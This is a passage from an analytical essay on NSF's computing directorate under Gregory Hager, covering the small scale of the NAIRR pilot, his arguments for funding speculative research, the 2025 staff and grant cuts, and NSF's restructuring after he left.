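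The small scale is a bigger problem. The task force's $2.6 billion comes to about $430 million a year. The two largest pledges with a dollar value, from NVIDIA and Microsoft, total $50 million. The $30 million that NSF requested for fiscal 2025 would not have closed the gap. In 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park added a million hours of GPU time, enough to keep 1,000 GPUs busy for only six weeks.

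NAIRR is also small next to NSF's other computing services. Apon (2026), a program officer in the office that runs them, said that more than 25,000 researchers and students use the office's resources.

How much this matters depends on the user. Many scientists who use AI as a tool need only a modest award. One group building a model to diagnose epilepsy cut its training time from a few weeks to a few days, according to Government Technology. For students, computing may not be the main shortage. The education company Vocareum offered notebooks for 20,000 students, more than three times as many students as NSF had counted in the whole pilot by early 2026. If those figures are comparable, colleges probably lack teachers and courses more than notebooks, which supports Hager's emphasis on education.

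The pilot does least for researchers who want to train models as capable as the companies' best, or study the inner workings of such models. They can do valuable work on smaller open models, but some problems may appear only in larger ones. The Operations Center will make it easier to share the computing NAIRR has, and the hubs may add more, but neither program commits NSF to buying computing on the scale that Clark's big-ticket projects would need.

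## What the government should fund, and the change of administration

NSF has to divide its money between research that should yield benefits soon and ideas that may never lead to anything. In his March 2025 letter, Hager defended funding both. The letter is the closest he came in office to stating a general view of what the government should fund, and it appeared weeks after NSF began dismissing staff.

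### The case for speculative research

Hager (2025) began with the Turing Award given to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. NSF had funded a significant part of Barto's work, which now influences chatbots and supply chain management.

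Hager wrote more generally that much of the research that matters today began as ideas that took "imagination and risk-taking", and he put deep learning, cryptography and wireless communications in the same class. He gave the AI institutes and SaTC 2.0 as examples of work that has an effect much sooner, where researchers might get a striking result, hand a tool over to users, or see a student take the work to a startup. He concluded that a funding agency needs both kinds "in appropriate measure".

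Reinforcement learning shows that a speculative grant can pay off, but not that such grants pay off on average, because Hager picked the example after it had succeeded. Suppose NSF makes 1,000 speculative grants of $500,000 each, and 999 of them lead nowhere. If the last one produces $10 billion in benefits, the program has returned 20 times its cost. If it produces $100 million, the program has lost four-fifths of its money. NSF could celebrate the successful grant in its newsletter in either case. There is also a new Turing Award every year, and in the spring of 2026 NSF's computing letter celebrated the next one, for Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, pioneers of quantum information science.

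Hager ended by asking researchers for stories about the origins and effects of key ideas in computing, to mark CISE's 40th anniversary, which NSF celebrated in May 2026. The request is natural for an anniversary, but it is a poor way to collect evidence because hardly anyone will send in the story of a grant that produced nothing. A random sample of NSF's computing grants from the 1980s would provide better evidence.

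Hager had given Congress stronger evidence ten years earlier, a National Research Council chart nicknamed the "tire tracks" diagram. It traces academic research, industrial research and products across many fields of computing. According to *Federal Funding of Academic Research* in Communications of the ACM, the 2009 version of the report covered companies with an estimated $500 billion in annual revenue. A pattern that repeats across many fields is harder to attribute to luck than a single prize. But the chart leaves out fields that produced no industry, and it can't show what companies would have invented without the grants.

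Even so, Hager was probably right that speculative research is worth funding. At $1 billion a year, roughly its recent budget, CISE would have cost $40 billion over its 40 years. That is less than a tenth of those companies' annual revenue. Revenue isn't the same as benefit, and NSF can claim only part of the credit, but the gap is large enough that the funding could be worthwhile even if a great many projects failed.

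The letter is much less helpful on what share of funding should go to speculative research. In principle, NSF should move money toward it until the next dollar spent there does as much good as the next dollar spent on practical work, but nobody can measure that in time. If an idea takes 30 years to mature, the results of 2025 grants will come too late to guide the 2026 budget. Hager also sorted his examples by how they had turned out, while program officers have to sort proposals before they know the results.

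He also counted impact as if it were all good. In the same newsletter, NSF profiled Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, who works on a weakness of reinforcement learning. Designing rewards for complex tasks is "difficult and prone to errors", so Alur's group states the goal in logical rules instead. The group showed that no learning method of this kind can guarantee success if the task has no time limit, and developed efficient methods for tasks that have one. Hager could have made a good argument that Barto and Sutton's success had created new problems for basic research to solve.

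### What he told Congress in 2015

A more practical way to set the proportion is to ask what others will fund. Companies have good reason to fund research that makes money in two years, but little reason to fund an idea that a competitor might exploit in thirty. At the 2015 hearing on federal computing research, Representative Gary Palmer asked whether companies could do more of the short-term work and leave the rest to the government. Hager replied that few companies still had research groups, with Microsoft an exception, so universities had to do both short-term and long-term work. That is no longer true of AI, where the leading companies now do a great deal of research, so NSF has less reason to pay for quick results in AI than Hager's testimony suggested.

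Hager was there to present his advisory group's review, which he fully endorsed. He told the subcommittee that young professors are tempted to work on "concrete and short-term problems" because more agencies will fund them and quick results help a career. He warned that the country was "eating our seed corn", meaning that companies were hiring the professors and graduate students who would otherwise train the next generation. He also said that automated driving had grown out of research that NSF and the Defense Department's research agency began supporting more than 30 years earlier, the kind of historical example he would use again in 2025.

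Members sent more questions after the hearing. The printed record from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology swaps two of the headings on the answers. The answers under Hager's name are by Edward Seidel, who mentions in them that he directs the Illinois supercomputing center. Hager's own answers come next, under Seidel's name.

Hager was more outspoken in these answers than in any of his CISE letters. Asked what Congress should fund when budgets are tight, he wrote that "top down" choices might cause "more inefficiencies than benefits" and that it should let the agencies set their own priorities. He complained that some major programs funded fewer than one proposal in ten, which wasted researchers' time and drove younger people out of science. Even after a run of cyberattacks, he advised against moving too much existing money into cybersecurity, because researchers often need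 two to four years to become useful in a new field.

Hager's group wanted NSF to fund work on the foundations of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. It also wanted computer scientists to study privacy with legal scholars and social scientists, partly to inform "the drafting of policies and regulations". The closest Hager came to that idea in his CISE letters was a mention of car security.

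In office, Hager kept the historical argument and the call for balance, but dropped the complaint that money was short and the advice that politicians should leave the choices to the agencies. His change of job probably explains most of this, since an agency official is expected to defend the president's budget, while a professor can tell Congress that its budget is too small.

### Two sides of Vannevar Bush

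In an August 2024 letter, Hager argued for research by describing its benefits. He quoted Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research and whose 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, led to the creation of NSF. Bush wrote that a nation can't secure its "health, prosperity, and security" without scientific progress. Hager said that much of CISE's work served prosperity and security, but he devoted the letter to health. He described three programs: one on predicting and preventing pandemics, one on medical uses of AI and data science, and one on computational neuroscience.

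Bush also made an argument that suits the March letter better. In a passage that Computational Complexity's *A Bittersweet Anniversary* (2025) quotes, he called research "necessarily speculative" and wanted to keep it out of agencies that have to produce immediate results. The two arguments are in tension. In early 2025 NSF had to defend almost everything it funded, and an agency that justifies its programs by their benefits will find it hard to defend a project with no foreseeable benefit.

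### The cuts of early 2025

According to Nover (2025), in *Trump cuts come to the National Science Foundation*, NSF laid off 170 employees, about a tenth of its staff, in February 2025, including AI specialists. After a court ruling, NSF said in March that it would take back 84 of the 170.

In March, NSF's *Letter to the Community* reported that the agency had issued 95% as much funding as at the same point a year earlier and made more than 600 awards. But on 16 April, all new awards stopped after the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, intervened. NSF staff told R&D World that hundreds of proposals the agency had already approved went back for "mitigation work". NSF also cut its main graduate fellowship program to 1,000 places, about half the usual number.

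NSF then announced that it was ending more than 400 grants that it linked to diversity, equity and inclusion or to combating misinformation. A week later, on 24 April, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned with 16 months left in his six-year term, as Zhang (2025) reported in *NSF Director Resigns Amid Mass Grant Cuts, Looming Layoffs*. Panchanathan gave no reason, but Diverse's *NSF Director Resigns Amid White House Budget Cuts and Staff Reduction Directives* (2025) suggests that he resigned over White House orders to accept a 55% budget cut and dismiss half of the agency's 1,700 employees.

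CISE also lost the outside advisers whose meeting had taken up most of Hager's first newsletter. In April he told readers that, following an executive order, the committees supporting CISE no longer existed. A month earlier, the newsletter had advertised a May meeting of NSF's advisory committee on research computing.

### The April letter and two farewells

In his April letter in NSF's newsletter, Hager wrote that the agency was going through a "significant period of transition" as it aligned itself with the new administration. He added that much of CISE's work fitted the vision of the new White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and that AI and quantum technologies "remain key priorities". AI, he wrote, now shaped nearly every part of computing, from building systems to improving cybersecurity, as well as fields such as health and education.

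Hager mentioned changes to "advisory structures and agency priorities" but not the dismissals, the canceled grants or the halt to new awards. He thanked Panchanathan and the advisory committee by name.

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments, could be much blunter. In a statement dated 18 February, *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing* (CRA, 2025), it called the February dismissals a "self-inflicted setback" and "pennywise and pound foolish". CRA pointed out that CISE supports nearly 80% of basic computing research at American universities and that NSF spends less than 9% of its money on overhead.

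Hager was still cautious in his official farewell. He acknowledged "added challenges and uncertainty", urged researchers to keep explaining why computing research matters, and gave no reason for leaving. He could name only an acting successor, whereas his predecessor, Margaret Martonosi, had reported in NSF's *A Fond Farewell* that a search for a permanent one was under way.

He gave his reasons in a second message, sent through CRA. As Computational Complexity quotes it, he wrote that his ability to carry out his vision and provide "authentic leadership" had shrunk so far that he could have "more impact outside NSF than within it". He also wrote that leaving "allows me to speak more clearly in my own language", a line he borrowed from Alondra Nelson, who had just resigned from the National Science Board, which oversees NSF. Nelson had written that a member of the DOGE team watched the board's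 private deliberations by video.

Hager promised to go on making the case for computing research. No later public statement by him about NSF has surfaced.

### Reading the change in wording

Hager's emphasis clearly changed between late 2024 and April 2025, but so did his subjects:

| Date | Subject | Characteristic wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Computing and health | "prosperity and security"; "diverse populations" |
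| September 2024 | AI test beds | "safe, secure, and responsible" |
| November 2024 | AI education | "must reach everyone, everywhere" |
| December 2024 | Cybersecurity; AI and jobs | "distributed equitably"; "trustworthy" |
| March 2025 | The Turing Award | "imagination and risk-taking" |
| April 2025 | Changes at NSF | "national prosperity"; "the American people" |
| May 2025, through CRA | His departure | "national economic competitiveness" |

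Some of the difference comes from the subjects, since a report on AI and jobs leads more naturally to the question of who benefits than a Turing Award does. That can't be the whole explanation, because the April letter also covers AI in education and health, where Hager had worried about access in November, and he didn't return to it. By then NSF was canceling grants because of their connection with equity, so he had an obvious reason to avoid the word.

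He may also have been trying to protect CISE's budget. With a 55% cut proposed, it made sense to stress that computing served the administration's goals. A newsletter for researchers is an unusual place to lobby the White House, but Hager could have been showing his readers which arguments might work.

The economic language was not new. In *The Payoff of Investing in CS Research*, a blog post from his time as chair of the Computing Community Consortium, Hager (2016) discussed the return on federal investment in robotics research. In the passages that Computational Complexity quotes from the CRA message, he again argued from prosperity, competitiveness and defense, though he no longer had to please anyone at NSF. Some of that phrasing closely follows the 1950 law that created the agency. CRA made much the same argument, citing a $2 trillion industry and national security in its protest over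 the dismissals, and competition from China in an earlier statement against cutting NSF's budget.

So the removal of "equitably" reveals more about Hager than the addition of "prosperity" in April, which reveals little. He most likely chose, from arguments he already believed, the ones the administration would accept. It's unclear from the letters whether he or someone else at NSF took out the rest, or how much he minded. His remark about speaking in his own language suggests that he did mind, but he didn't say which words he had been unable to use.

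### NSF after Hager

FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages from April and May 2025 involving Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate at NSF. The messages suggest that Terrell recommended ending grants from programs that Congress had required, and that he used a list from the Florida governor's office. On 19 May, ten days after Hager left, Terrell wrote that the White House had "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants" to end. Kratsios had told Congress that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds. A White House spokesperson said that Kratsios was speaking only for his own office.

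Congress rejected the proposed budget cut. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026 and kept the main research account at its 2024 level of about $7.2 billion. But NSF shifted money within that account, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. The six older research directorates, including CISE, lost a combined $860 million, or 16%, while the newer technology directorate grew by 46%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six fell by more than that.

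Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF withheld $1.4 billion Congress had intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget. This may overlap with the shifts Widder describes, so the two sums shouldn't be added.

NSF has also abolished its 37 divisions and reorganized CISE into thematic sections, including one called Computing and AI Foundations. Researchers on loan from universities no longer hold supervisory jobs at the agency, Widder writes, so a professor could no longer easily run part of NSF temporarily, as Hager did. The administration dismissed the National Science Board in April 2026.

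On 10 September 2026, NSF's acting head set out a new direction for the agency in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). Stone began with Vannevar Bush, as Hager had, and addressed much the same problem as the March letter. NSF would let exceptional researchers request awards of five years or longer, and would offer quick, short grants for exploratory ideas based on proposals of a few pages. It would also try "Golden Tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of a panel might reject.

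These are sensible ways to support the kind of research Hager was defending, since a committee can easily vote down an idea that only one member finds exciting. Stone also promised to balance projects that scientists choose against goals that NSF sets, but did not say what share each would get, so "appropriate measure" is as vague as it was in Hager's letter. Meanwhile, Widder cites reporting by *Science* that NSF was cutting hundreds of core programs by 20 to 30% or more.

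Hager argued in 2015 that agencies should set their own priorities. Stone's plan only partly fits that view, because Stone presented it as consistent with the White House's science strategy and budget priorities.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected the next day. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026), she questioned whether Stone and Kratsios had the authority to make such changes without Congress, told NSF to "stop, take 10 steps back", and promised oversight. Widder (2026) writes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the committees that set NSF's budget "never stopped defending it". They protected the total for research in 2026 but couldn't make NSF keep to the 5% limit.
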